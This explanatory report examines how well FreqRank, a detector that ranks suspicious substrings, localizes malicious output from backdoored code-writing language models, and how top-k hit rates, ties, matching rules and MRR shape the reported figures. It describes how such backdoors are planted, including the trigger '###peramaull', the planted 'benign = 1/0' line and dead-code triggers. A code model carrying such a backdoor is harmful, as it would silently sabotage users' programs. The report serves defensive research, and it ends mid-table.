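# Measuring whether a detector ranks the malicious output among its top few suggestions

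## What a ranked list of suspicious outputs is, and how one detector builds it

A ranking detector is a security tool that lists suspicious items, most suspicious first, for a human reviewer to judge. Such tools are often measured by their top-k hit rate, the share of test cases in which the malicious item is among the first k on the list. FreqRank is a ranking detector for language models that write code. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FreqRank puts the malicious part of a model's output among its top five suggestions in 98% of cases. The meaning of that figure depends on the attack FreqRank faces and how it builds its list.

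### Backdoors in code-writing models

A code-writing language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code to produce code, or text about code, in response to a prompt. A programmer can give it the opening of a function and get the rest (code completion), describe a function in words and get the code (code generation), or paste in a function and get a short description of it (code summarization).

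A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other pattern. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary images, without the patch, may well see nothing wrong.

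An attacker who backdoors a model that writes code wants it to insert a particular piece of text, called the malicious string, into its output. Borana and colleagues chose "###peramaull" as the trigger. Python ignores everything on a line after a # sign, so the trigger looks like an odd comment and does not change what the program does. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model is supposed to add the line "benign = 1/0" to the code it writes. A program that reaches this line stops with an error because it divides by zero. For summaries, the malicious string is "This is a benign summary". These strings are stand-ins, since a real attacker would presumably prefer a line that opens a security hole to one that crashes the program.

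Real triggers could also be harder to spot. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, point out that the rare nonsense words attackers use as triggers in ordinary prose may break a program. They used dead code instead, such as an "if" statement that checks whether the sine of 0.7 is below −1. This is never true, so the statement activates the backdoor without changing what the program does.

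Borana and colleagues assume that the attacker is a malicious company offering a ready-made code model. The company controls the training data and the whole training process. It can plant the backdoor either by fine-tuning (further training on examples that pair the trigger with the malicious string) or through hidden instructions that accompany every prompt. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) lists among the field's basic findings that planting a backdoor through fine-tuning gets easier as the attacker alters more of the training data. The defender is a customer who can send the model unlimited inputs but sees only the text it returns. Many older defences don't help this customer. Those in NIST's overview mostly search the training data for poisoned examples or examine the inside of the model, and researchers designed most of them for image classifiers.

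### From one input to a ranked list

FreqRank relies on a simple regularity. If the trigger stays in the input while the text around it changes, the model's output should change too, except for the malicious string, which should keep coming back. The procedure for one input is as follows:

1. FreqRank takes ten snippets of code or text, drawn at random from the dataset, and inserts each into a copy of the input. This gives ten variants, or mutants.
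2. It sends all ten to the model and collects ten outputs.
3. It extracts the substrings (unbroken runs of characters) that the outputs have in common, and filters out repeats.
4. It sorts the remaining substrings by length and keeps the ten longest.
5. It sorts these ten again, this time by the number of outputs that contain each of them.

Each entry in the final list is a candidate. The second sort must be stable, meaning candidates with equal counts keep the order they already had, so the longer ones come first.

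Both sorts are necessary. Any two pieces of Python share many short fragments, such as an equals sign with a space on each side, and these occur in nearly every output, so they would fill the top of a list sorted by frequency alone. Keeping only the ten longest strings removes these fragments, and sorting by count then moves up the strings that survived most of the changes to the input. The drawback is that frequency has no effect until after the length cut. The malicious string "benign = 1/0" is only 12 characters long, so if ten longer strings recur in even a few outputs, the cut removes it, however often it occurs.

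In *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, Borana and colleagues write only that the filter in step 3 finds the "unique" substrings. Liang (2025), a co-author, adds in a blog post that it removes redundant substrings and those that are subsets of others. Without that, one harmless passage could fill the whole list. For example, a 20-character passage shared by several outputs contains two fragments of 19 characters, three of 18 and four of 17. With the passage itself, that makes ten candidates, all longer than "benign = 1/0". But if the filter dropped a short string that occurs in every output because it is part of a longer one that occurs in only two, it would lose the better evidence. Neither the paper nor the post explains how the filter handles this case.

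Once a reviewer has picked out the malicious string, FreqRank can use the same ranking method to look for the trigger. It gathers the inputs that led to outputs with the malicious string and ranks the substrings those inputs share.

### A worked example

The following example uses four invented outputs instead of ten. The input is the start of a function that divides a by b, followed by the trigger, and each output comes from a different mutant. To make the example easier to work through by hand, only whole lines count as substrings, though FreqRank also considers parts of lines and passages that span several lines.

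| Output | Lines that the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | `result = a / b`, then `benign = 1/0`, then `return result` |
| 2 | `benign = 1/0`, then `a = int(a)`, then `result = float(a) / b`, then `return result` |
| 3 | `a = int(a)`, then `benign = 1/0`, then `return a / b` |
| 4 | `result = a / b`, then `print(result)`, then `return result` |

The backdoor did not activate in output 4. The candidates are the four lines that occur in more than one output. Three other lines occur only once, so the detector drops them.

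| Candidate | Length in characters | Outputs that contain it | Place by length | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return result` | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `benign = 1/0` | 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| `result = a / b` | 14 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `a = int(a)` | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Sorting by length puts the harmless division first. The second sort, by the number of outputs that contain each string, moves it below the other two candidates, because it appears in two outputs and they each appear in three. The sort is stable, so the tied candidates stay in order of length. "return result" is one character longer than the malicious string, so it ranks first and the malicious string second. This case would count as a failure in a test that checked only first place, but as a success in one that checked the first five.

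The example also shows that the harmless text competing with the malicious string is boilerplate, lines that a model writes for almost any version of the same request. Changing the surrounding snippet does little to remove this text, since the task in the prompt is still the same.

### The models and the test

Borana and colleagues built nine backdoored models, one for each combination of three base models and the three tasks. They could fine-tune two of the base models, Meta's CodeLlama and Google's CodeGemma, because their weights are openly available. For each task, they fine-tuned on 90,000 Python examples from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code, and 5,400 of these (6%) contained the trigger and the malicious string. The third base model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a commercial model, and they wrote the backdoor into its system instructions.

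To check that the backdoors worked, each of the nine models received 952 inputs containing the trigger. The attack success rate, which is the share of these inputs for which a model's response contained the malicious string, averaged 86.6% across the models.

| Base model | Size | How the backdoor got in | Attack success rate over the three tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 76.6% to 81.9% | 80.0% |
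| CodeGemma | 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 78.8% to 84.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not public | System instructions | 95.7% to 99.7% | 98.2% |

The attack success rate measures the attack, not FreqRank. So does what Borana and colleagues call the false positive rate, which is how often the backdoored models produced the malicious string on inputs without the trigger, not how often FreqRank raises false alarms. It averaged 4.1% on the 952 inputs without the trigger. The backdoors were also somewhat visible on inputs without the trigger, where the backdoored models scored 13.7% lower on average than clean counterparts on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer.

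FreqRank can find the malicious string in 98% of cases, even though the models produce it on only 86.6% of triggered inputs, because it compares ten responses obtained by mutating the input. The attack success rate counts only one response per input. If a model produces the malicious string four times in five when triggered, the string will appear in about eight of the ten outputs, provided that the inserted snippets do not disturb the trigger. Eight occurrences are plenty for the second sort. With a weak backdoor, a string that appeared in only two or three of the ten outputs would have no advantage over any line of boilerplate that happened to recur.

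To test the detector itself, the researchers took 100 triggered inputs per model, generated ten mutants of each, and checked where the malicious string ranked in the resulting list. Each triggered input and its list make up one case, so the nine models give 900 cases, and the 98% is an average over them.

All nine backdoors come from the same laboratory as the detector, and between them they use one trigger and two malicious strings. A tenth model, from Li and colleagues, offers some check on this. They planted their backdoors earlier, during the general training that precedes fine-tuning, so that the backdoors would survive when a victim fine-tuned the model for his own task. The model's malicious string is code that creates an array of 405 elements and then writes just past the end. Borana and colleagues ran FreqRank on 100 inputs that set off this backdoor, and the string was in the top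 five every time.

That is useful evidence that the method does not depend on one way of poisoning a model, but it is less informative about harder targets. The string is 56 characters long, against 12 for "benign = 1/0", so it has a large advantage in a procedure that sorts by length first. Li and colleagues also built their model to sabotage code in three ways: inserting faulty code, deleting a statement, and changing an operator, for instance from "equal to" to "not equal to". The test covered only insertion. Borana and colleagues concede that FreqRank might not as easily detect a backdoor that deletes a line. The algorithm can rank only text that is present. A changed operator is also difficult because it leaves only a character or so of malicious text, inside a line that otherwise belongs in the program.

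### Why a reviewer might want a list

A flagging detector instead marks each item as malicious or not, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. CodeTracer, the subject of *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), is a flagging detector that looks for poisoned examples in a code model's fine-tuning data. In most of its tests, 20 of the 80,020 training examples are malicious, and its detection accuracy is the share of all 80,020 that it classifies correctly.

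A developer who learns only that a forty-line function from a code model is suspicious still has to find the bad line. Borana and colleagues made the malicious string only one component of the output, surrounded by ordinary code, because they considered this closer to a realistic attack. Liang's stated aim for FreqRank is to locate the malicious text as well as determine whether there is a backdoor. A list of short strings points the developer to specific text, and it also allows for mistakes, since a developer who sees that the first suggestion is boilerplate can move on to the second.

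Researchers in anomaly detection, the wider study of how to find unusual items in data, have long had to choose between yes-or-no labels and scores. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) recommends labels where the next step is automatic, and scores where a person has to choose which items to look at first. According to *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (2024), examining every item would take too long, so the analyst typically starts at the top of the ranking and works down in batches, as far as time and tolerance for error allow. An item's exact position then matters less than the batch it falls into, which is a fair argument for reporting a top-five rate. A developer who is going to read five short strings anyway loses little if the malicious one is third.

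A drawback of ranking, according to the *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), is that the analyst has to decide where to stop, and outside pressures may drive this decision without anyone saying so. The survey also observes that scores can always be converted into labels by applying a threshold, but labels cannot be converted back. A position in a list carries less information than a score, because every list has a first place and being first shows only that an item is more suspicious than the others. FreqRank does compute something closer to a score, the number of outputs that contain each candidate. A rule could raise an alarm when a long string occurs in at least eight outputs out of ten, but harmless boilerplate can also occur that often. Borana and colleagues set no such threshold, although they do outline an automatic check of the top suggestions.

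### What "in the top five" asserts

The 98% figure applies only to models that have a backdoor and inputs that contain the trigger. In those cases, one of FreqRank's first five candidates nearly always matches the string that the researchers planted. The researchers knew that string in advance, but a developer using the tool would have to recognise the malicious line among several others that the model also wrote repeatedly. A line like "benign = 1/0" is quick to spot, while a subtly unsafe call to a software library might require an expert. The experiment did not test this step with human reviewers.

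The figure also gives all five places equal weight, so a malicious string ranked fifth, behind four pieces of boilerplate, counts as much as one ranked first. FreqRank ranks the malicious string first only 69% of the time.

More important for anyone using the tool on an unknown model, all 900 cases involved both a backdoor and a trigger. FreqRank produces a list whenever outputs share text, and a clean model's outputs do. Removing "benign = 1/0" from the four invented outputs above leaves three candidates, with "return result" still at the top. A reviewer would then have a list of only harmless code. The 98% does not cover that situation, and the reviewer cannot use it to tell such a list from one that contains an attack.

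## Deciding what counts as a hit

A top-five rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cases. Counting either requires deciding what the detector ranks, what qualifies as a match and which cases belong in the test. Borana and colleagues leave several of these decisions unstated. Researchers in fault localization, who build tools that rank the parts of a program by how likely each is to contain a bug, face the same decisions, and their results show how much these choices can change the rate. It is best to make them before the test, because a researcher who has seen the results can pick whichever rule gives the better figure.

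### The unit on the list

A detector can rank whole documents, functions, lines, substrings or tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Large units are easier to rank well because there are fewer of them, but the reviewer has to search inside each one.

Two studies of Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java programs, give a rough idea of how much the unit being ranked affects the score. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) ranked single statements. The best individual technique it tested put a faulty statement first for 24 of 357 bugs, or 7%. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (Lou, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2019) ranked methods, which are Java's functions, on a later version of the collection with 395 bugs. The best existing techniques it compared against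 put the faulty method first for 117 bugs, or 30%. The bugs and techniques differ somewhat between the studies, but much of the gap probably comes from the unit. Lou and colleagues chose methods because they considered classes too coarse, and single statements too fine to keep useful context.

Malicious text can also spread over several units. The array-overrunning string in Li and colleagues' backdoored model consists of three statements. If each is on its own line, a detector that ranks lines has three correct answers. Zou and colleagues count a bug as located if any one of its faulty statements is located, assuming that a developer who finds one can work out the others. That assumption is less safe for an attack, because the first statement, "int edg = 405;", only sets a variable, and a reviewer who saw nothing else would probably move on. A stricter test would count a hit only if the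 top few suggestions include the line that does the damage.

### The matching rule

FreqRank's candidates are substrings of any length, so they can start before the malicious string, stop partway through it or run into the next line. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* describes the check only as whether the malicious output is among the ranked strings. The invented example below shows why that is not precise enough. It lists candidates from ten outputs in FreqRank's order (by count, then by length), and the malicious string is again "benign = 1/0".

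| Place | Candidate | Outputs that contain it | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return result` | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | `benign = 1` | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | `benign = 1/0`, a line break, `return result` | 8 | 26 |
| 4 | `result = float(a) / b` | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | `raise ValueError` | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | `benign = 1/0` | 8 | 12 |

Four matching rules give three different places:

- **Exact equality:** the candidate must be the malicious string and nothing else. The string ranks sixth, so the case is a miss.
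- **Containment:** the candidate must include the whole malicious string. It ranks third, a hit.
- **Partial overlap:** the candidate must share, say, at least half of the malicious string's characters. It ranks second, also a hit.
- **Same meaning:** the candidate must do the same harm, whatever its wording. It ranks third.

Partial overlap is too generous here, because "benign = 1" is an ordinary assignment and leaves out the division by zero. Containment would count a candidate that reproduced a forty-line function as a hit if it included the malicious line, although it would hardly help the reviewer find that line. A limit on surplus text would prevent this. If the malicious string had to make up at least half of the candidate, the third-place candidate would narrowly fail, with 12 characters out of 26, and the rank would drop back to sixth.

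Exact equality is easy to apply but fragile. Borana and colleagues print the malicious string as "benign = 1/0", "benign= 1/0" and "benign = 1 / 0". These differ only in spacing and do the same thing in Python, but exact equality treats them as different strings. A same-meaning rule would match all three, and would also catch an attacker who wrote 2/0 in some outputs. But a person or another model would have to judge each candidate, and any mistakes they made would affect the hit rate.

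FreqRank's 98% is probably not based on exact matches. Generated code normally has a line break and some indentation around an inserted line, and these recur with it, so the longest shared passage is usually a little longer than the malicious string. Unless FreqRank's filter already trims the extra text, Borana and colleagues must have either trimmed it before comparing or accepted candidates that included it. Trimming whitespace would matter little, but accepting any amount of surrounding code would make the 98% a weaker result.

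### Near-duplicates

Three of the six candidates in the list above come from the same malicious line. A test should count them as one hit, at the rank of the highest candidate that satisfies the matching rule. Similarly, *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2023) counts only the highest-ranked faulty method when a bug spans several methods.

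Near-duplicates also take up places among the top suggestions. If five versions of one harmless passage fill the top five, there is no room for the malicious string. Five versions of the malicious string would count as a hit, but the reviewer would see only one distinct suggestion. A random ordering is also more likely to produce a hit when several candidates match the malicious string.

The obvious remedy is to merge overlapping candidates before ranking, but this can change the result as much as the matching rule does. Suppose the detector drops every candidate that is part of a longer one, as FreqRank's filter does according to Liang's blog post. In the invented list, the 26-character passage contains "return result", "benign = 1" and "benign = 1/0", so all three disappear and the passage moves up to first place. Although the model's outputs have not changed, the malicious string now ranks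 first instead of third under containment, and under exact equality it is no longer on the list.

### Ties

Detectors often give several candidates the same score. FreqRank scores a string by how many outputs contain it, and a candidate must appear in at least two. With ten outputs, only nine scores are possible, from two to ten, so a list of ten candidates always includes at least one tie. With three outputs, the only possible scores are two and three, so most of the order depends on the tie-breaker, string length.

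In this second invented list, three candidates share a count of seven:

| Place | Candidate | Outputs that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return result` | 10 |
| 2 | `result = a / b` | 9 |
| 3 | `a = int(a)` | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | `print(result)`, `b = float(b)`, `benign = 1/0` | 7 each |

The malicious string could be fourth, fifth or sixth, and the convention for ties decides whether the case is a hit:

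| Convention | Rank | Hit in the top four? | Hit in the top five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Average | 5 | No | Yes |
| Worst case | 6 | No | No |
| Random order | 4, 5 or 6 | One time in three | Two times in three |

If every case in a test looked like this one, the top-five rate would be 100% under the first two conventions, 0% under the third and about 67% under the last.

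Fault localization has no single standard for ranking tied methods. Kim and colleagues use the worst case, giving them all the lowest rank in the tie. *Large Language Models in Fault Localisation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the average rank. It compares ChatGPT with older tools, and only the older tools produce tied scores, because ChatGPT returns its suspects already in order. A worst-case rule could therefore have lowered the older tools' results, but not raised them, and would not have affected ChatGPT's.

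Zou and colleagues object that the average is unfair when several of the tied items are correct. If all of them are, the first one the developer reads is correct in any order. They therefore use the expected rank of the first correct item. For a group of t tied items that starts at place P and includes m correct ones, their formula simplifies to P + (t − m)/(m + 1). With one correct item among three that start at place 4, this gives 4 + 2/2 = 5, the same as the average. With two correct items, it gives 4 + 1/3, or about 4.3.

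The best-case convention for ties is the one to avoid, because a detector that gave every candidate the same score would have a perfect first-place rate without having ranked anything. Some tools in Zou and colleagues' study come close to this. BugLocator, for example, scores whole files, so every statement in a file has the same score. Under the expected-rank rule, it located none of the 357 bugs in its top five.

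FreqRank breaks ties by ranking longer strings first, so in the second list "print(result)", with 13 characters, takes fourth place. The other two tied strings have 12 characters each, so fifth place goes to whichever the program stored first, and that decides whether the list counts as a hit. A fixed rule like this makes results repeatable, but this one puts short malicious strings at a disadvantage.

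### Empty lists and lists without a match

Sometimes the malicious item is not on the list, or the detector returns no list. These cases should stay in the denominator and count as misses, because the tool did not help the user. A study of bug location in Dafny shows how much the hit rate depends on this choice.

Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer also writes down what the code must achieve, and a verifier tries to prove that it does. When the proof fails, the verifier reports the condition that failed, but often not the line responsible. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to rank the lines of such a program in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*. They automatically made small changes to 785 Dafny programs, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another, and obtained 57,925 valid programs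 that fail verification. They randomly sampled 500 of these and located each fault by comparing the changed program with the original.

Besides the top-one, top-three and top-five rates, Silva and colleagues report a found rate, the share of cases in which the faulty line appears anywhere on the list, and an empty rate, the share in which the method returns no lines. Together these rates divide the 500 cases into four outcomes. The two middle columns below come from subtraction, and all figures are rounded percentages.

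| Method | Fault in the top five | Fault lower on the list | List without the fault | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNTM, which combines several failing paths that the verifier finds | 78 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| SNAP, which runs tests and looks for suspicious program states | 32 | 15 | 14 | 39 |
| Language model, given only the code | 68 | 5 | 26 | 1 |
| Language model, also given the verifier's error message | 50 | 1 | 49 | 0 |
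| Lines of the failing method in random order | 35 | 60 | 4 | 1 |

Whether SNAP beats random order depends on which programs are counted. Across all programs, its top-five rate is 32%, slightly worse than random order. But SNAP returned nothing for 196 programs, mostly because its test generator was an early prototype that could not handle them. Silva and colleagues also give results for the 297 programs on which every method returned a list, where SNAP reaches 53% and random order 39%.

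The 53% is evidence that SNAP's ranking has some value when it works, and the 32% is what a user could expect on programs like these. The 297 programs seem somewhat easier, since CNTM's rate also rises on them, from 78% to 83%.

A low empty rate does not by itself show that a detector is good. The language model that received the error message always returned a list, but about half of its lists did not include the faulty line. Often it listed the condition that had failed, which the verifier had already reported. A wrong list is arguably worse for a reviewer than an empty one, because it takes time to read. Both count as misses in a top-five rate, which is a good reason to publish the empty rate separately.

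Some tests discard unusable answers instead of counting them as failures. When ChatGPT's answer did not follow the required format, Wu and colleagues sent the prompt again until it did. This is reasonable if a user would do the same, but the published rate doesn't show how often the first answer was unusable.

Leaving out a difficult group of cases has a similar effect. One of Kim and colleagues' models ranks the faulty method first for 85 of 357 bugs, or 24%. Their best model has no results for the Closure compiler, the project with the most bugs. Without Closure, the first model's figure rises to 74 of 224, or 33%, which is the fair figure to compare with the best model's.

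Excluding bugs from the score is easier to defend when the user can tell in advance which bugs are excluded. Zou and colleagues tested a technique that reads the stack trace, the record of which functions were active when a program crashed, and returns an empty list for bugs that don't cause a crash. It located 38 bugs in its top five suggestions, which is 11% of all 357 bugs but 42% of the 90 that caused crashes. A developer knows whether the program has crashed, so the 42% is a fair guide to whether the technique is worth using after a crash.

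Borana and colleagues publish neither a found rate nor an empty rate. Their nine top-five rates add up to 885 hits in 900 cases, which leaves 15 misses. FreqRank lists ten strings, so the malicious string may have been sixth to tenth in some of these misses and absent in others. The difference matters for improving the tool, because a reviewer could find a string in seventh place by reading further, but recovering one that the length cut had removed would require changing the algorithm.

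### Attacks that leave nothing to rank

A backdoor can do harm by removing text, such as the line that checks a password. Borana and colleagues concede that FreqRank might miss such a backdoor, and their test on Li and colleagues' model covered only insertions. That model's sabotage also includes deletions and changed operators. If the test had included all three kinds in equal numbers, and FreqRank had missed every deletion and changed operator, the top-five rate would have been 33% instead of 100%.

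When the correct repair only adds lines, Zou and colleagues treat the statement immediately after the missing code as the faulty one, because that is where the developer has to make the change. This fault localization convention suits tools that rank locations in a program, but it would not suit FreqRank, which ranks recurring text. The line after a deleted password check is probably ordinary code that recurs in most outputs, so FreqRank could get credit for listing it without having detected anything.

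Missing code is difficult for other methods as well. Wu and colleagues examined 12 bugs that an older tool located and ChatGPT-4 did not, and attributed seven of them to missing logic. A test of a ranking detector can include attacks that leave code out and count them as misses, or it can report a rate only for attacks that insert text. The second option is acceptable if the restriction appears next to the rate, but a customer who suspects a model cannot know which kind of attack the model contains.

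### Triggered inputs or successful attacks

A trigger does not always work. The average attack success rate is 86.6%, and the responses from failed attacks contain nothing malicious to find. Even a perfect detector that examined one response per input could therefore have a hit rate no higher than 86.6% on all triggered inputs. On successful attacks alone, it would score 100%.

The second denominator is the better one for measuring the detector because it excludes cases where the attack failed. The first shows how often a triggered input leads to a correct warning, which also depends on the attack. A paper can report both if it gives the number of cases behind each.

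For FreqRank the distinction is less clear, because each case involves ten responses. "The attack worked" could mean that the original input produced the malicious string, that at least one of the ten mutants did, or that at least two did, the minimum for a shared substring. Borana and colleagues describe their cases as 100 samples that contain the trigger and do not mention removing any on which the attack failed.

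The results suggest that removing cases where the attack failed would make little difference. CodeLlama's backdoor for code summaries had the lowest attack success rate of the nine backdoors, at 76.6%, but FreqRank found the malicious string in all 100 of its cases. That would be almost impossible in a random sample if the attack always failed on about a quarter of the inputs, whatever the surrounding text. More likely, most inputs that failed once succeeded with other snippets around them. Gemini's backdoor for code completion succeeded on 95.7% of inputs, but FreqRank had its lowest top-five rate there, at 91%. Most of those nine misses probably happened because other text outranked the malicious string or pushed it off the list, so they would still count as misses if failed attacks were excluded.

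## Computing the hit rate and the scores reported beside it

Once a researcher has decided what counts as a match and how to treat ties, the result of each test case is the rank r of the first candidate that matches the malicious string. If nothing on the list matches, the case has no rank. The hit rate and the scores that papers report beside it each condense these ranks into a single figure. One detector can be better than another on one score and worse on a different score, because the scores penalise matches further down the list differently.

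### The hit rate

In terms of these ranks, the top-k hit rate is

hit@k = (number of cases with r ≤ k) / (number of all cases)

Each case scores 1 if its first match is among the first k candidates and 0 otherwise, and hit@k is the mean of these scores. LensKit's *Evaluating Top-N Rankings*, the documentation of a software package for testing recommender systems, defines a hit in the same way and groups the measure with those that ignore the order of the list.

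*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* gives the percentage of cases at each rank for each of the nine backdoored models. Every model had 100 cases, so the percentages are also counts, and adding them up gives the last two columns below.

| Rank k | Published average for this rank | Running total of the averages | Cases at this rank | hit@k from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 622 | 69.1% |
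| 2 | 17.6% | 86.7% | 159 | 86.8% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 93.2% | 59 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 96.5% | 30 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 98.1% | 15 | 98.3% |
| Not in the top five | | | 15 | |

The running total is slightly lower than the figure from the counts because Borana and colleagues truncated their averages to one decimal place instead of rounding them. Both methods give "about 98%".

The hit rate never falls as k grows, because a case with its match in the first two places also has it in the first three. Reporting hit@10 instead of hit@5 on the same lists therefore can't lower a paper's score, so the choice of k should depend on how many suggestions a reviewer has time to check. Most of FreqRank's gain comes early, with a second suggestion adding almost 18 percentage points and a fifth adding less than two.

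Because the nine models have equal numbers of cases, the average hit rate over models is the same as the average over cases. The two averages can differ when the numbers are unequal. For example, a detector that gets 810 hits in 900 cases on one model and 100 hits in 100 cases on another has a hit rate of 91% over cases and 95% over models. A paper should therefore state which average it reports.

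A report should not print more digits than the test supports. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, advises that one success more or less should change at most the last digit shown. (IR is information retrieval, the study of search engines and similar systems.) One case in 900 is worth 0.11 percentage points, which justifies one decimal for the overall rate, but the rates for single models should be whole percentages. Fuhr also recommends confidence intervals and uses the Wilson score interval for proportions. For 885 hits in 900 cases, it gives a 95% range of 97.3% to 99.0%. This range assumes that the cases are independent, but they come from only nine models, so the uncertainty about a new model is greater.

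The ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs had to name the object in a photograph, also used a top-five rate. The organisers gave each photograph a single correct label, although many photographs show several objects. With only one guess, a program that named the dog in a picture labelled "ball" would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The organisers therefore let each program submit five labels and counted an error only when all five were wrong. This top-5 error is 1 minus hit@5. That reason for allowing five answers doesn't apply to FreqRank, because the other four strings on its list are usually boilerplate that a reviewer has to read and dismiss.

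### Precision and recall

Two older measures count all the matches near the top of the list instead of asking whether there is at least one:

precision@k = (matching candidates in the first k) / k

recall@k = (matching candidates in the first k) / (all malicious items in the case)

If a case contains m malicious items, and m is no larger than k, precision@k cannot exceed m/k. With one malicious string, the highest possible precision@5 is 20%, and with three it is 60%. FreqRank's precision@5 is about 19.7%, assuming one match per list, which is 98% of the 20% maximum. Readers who don't know the maximum could take the score to mean that four alarms in five are false. Precision@k is of little use for single-string attacks because it always equals the hit rate divided by k.

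When there is only one malicious item, recall@k equals hit@k, which has led to some loose terminology. *A literature review on different types of empirically evaluated bug localization approaches* (Zamfirov, 2022) covers tools that look for faulty source files. It describes a widely used measure called "Recall at Top N", which counts the bugs for which at least one faulty file appears in the top N. This is a hit rate, and when a bug affects several files, the true recall may be much lower.

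An example in the online guide *Evaluation Metrics For Information Retrieval* shows how the measures differ. Its list has three relevant items, at ranks 1, 3 and 5. This report adds the hit column to the guide's example.

| k | Hit | Precision@k | Recall@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 |

As more suggestions are counted, precision can rise or fall, recall never falls, and the hit score reaches 1 at the first match and stays there. Suppose the three items are the three statements of an attack that overruns an array, and only one of them is in the top two suggestions. A reviewer who read both suggestions would have seen a third of the attack, but the case would already score 1 under hit@2. Recall@5 is therefore worth reporting beside the hit rate for attacks that spread over several places, though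 it would add nothing for FreqRank's one-line strings.

### Reciprocal rank and the number of strings read

The most common way to give credit for a higher place is the reciprocal rank, 1/r. A first place earns 1, a second 1/2, a third 1/3, and a miss earns 0. The mean over all cases is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. The counts in FreqRank's table give

MRR = (622 + 159/2 + 59/3 + 30/4 + 15/5) / 900 = 731.7 / 900 ≈ 0.81

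Borana and colleagues do not report this figure; it is calculated from their published table, as are the others in this part. The 15 misses barely affect it. If the malicious string had ranked sixth in all 15, earning 1/6 each time, the MRR would be 0.816 instead of 0.813.

For lists of five, the MRR is a weighted average of the five hit rates, with weights of 1/2 for hit@1, 1/6 for hit@2, 1/12 for hit@3, 1/20 for hit@4 and 1/5 for hit@5. Because half the weight is on first places, the MRR is useful to report alongside a top-five rate, though a paper that reports both hit@1 and hit@5 already gives most of the same information.

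A more concrete figure is the number of strings a reviewer reads. Assume that she starts at the top, stops when she reaches the malicious string, and gives up after five if it isn't there. She reads one string in 622 cases, two in 159, three in 59, four in 30 and five in the remaining 30, half of which are misses. That makes 1,387 strings in 900 cases, or about 1.5 per case. The same number follows from the hit rates, since she reads the second string only when the first was wrong, the third only when the first two were wrong, and so on:

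mean strings read = 5 − (hit@1 + hit@2 + hit@3 + hit@4) = 5 − 3.46 ≈ 1.54

The calculation assumes that she recognises the malicious string on sight. If she doubts herself and reads on to compare, the figure moves towards five.

The table below applies these measures to FreqRank's other tests and to two invented detectors. The second row comes from three more CodeLlama models that Borana and colleagues trained to respond to either of two triggers, with 100 cases for each trigger and task. The third row comes from the model that Li, Liu and colleagues had poisoned using a different method.

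| Lists | Cases | hit@1 | hit@5 | MRR | Mean strings read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqRank, nine models | 900 | 69.1% | 98.3% | 0.81 | 1.54 |
| FreqRank, models with two triggers | 600 | 68.7% | 97.2% | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| FreqRank, third-party model | 100 | 88.0% | 100% | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Invented: every hit in first place | 900 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Invented: every hit in fifth place | 900 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.20 | 5.00 |

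The two invented detectors have the same top-five rate as FreqRank, but the reviewer could almost trust the first suggestion from one of them and would have to read the other's whole list every time.

Reciprocal rank became a standard measure through a contest whose format was close to FreqRank's. In 1999, TREC-8, a round of NIST's retrieval evaluations, included a track for systems that answer questions, whereas earlier systems had mostly returned documents. According to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, a slide from the organisers, each system received 200 factual questions and could return up to five ranked answers to each, limited to 50 or 250 bytes per answer. The organisers scored the systems by the mean reciprocal rank of the first correct answer. Voorhees, in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report*, calls the track the first large-scale evaluation of question answering not restricted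 to one subject area, and reports that the most accurate systems found a correct answer to more than two thirds of the questions. LensKit traces the measure itself to a 1997 publication.

A second slide, NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, lists the measure's strengths and weaknesses. The measure handles questions without a correct answer well, by scoring them 0. However, it can take only six values per question, and it gives no credit for further correct answers or for indicating that the system has no answer. That last weakness applies to every measure in this section, since none gives a detector credit for returning an empty list when the model is clean.

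### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

The same slide says that reciprocal rank "averages well". Fuhr disagrees, and one of the ten rules in his article forbids computing the MRR. He compares two systems on three queries. System A returns its first relevant document at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and system B at rank 2 each time.

| | Ranks | Mean rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
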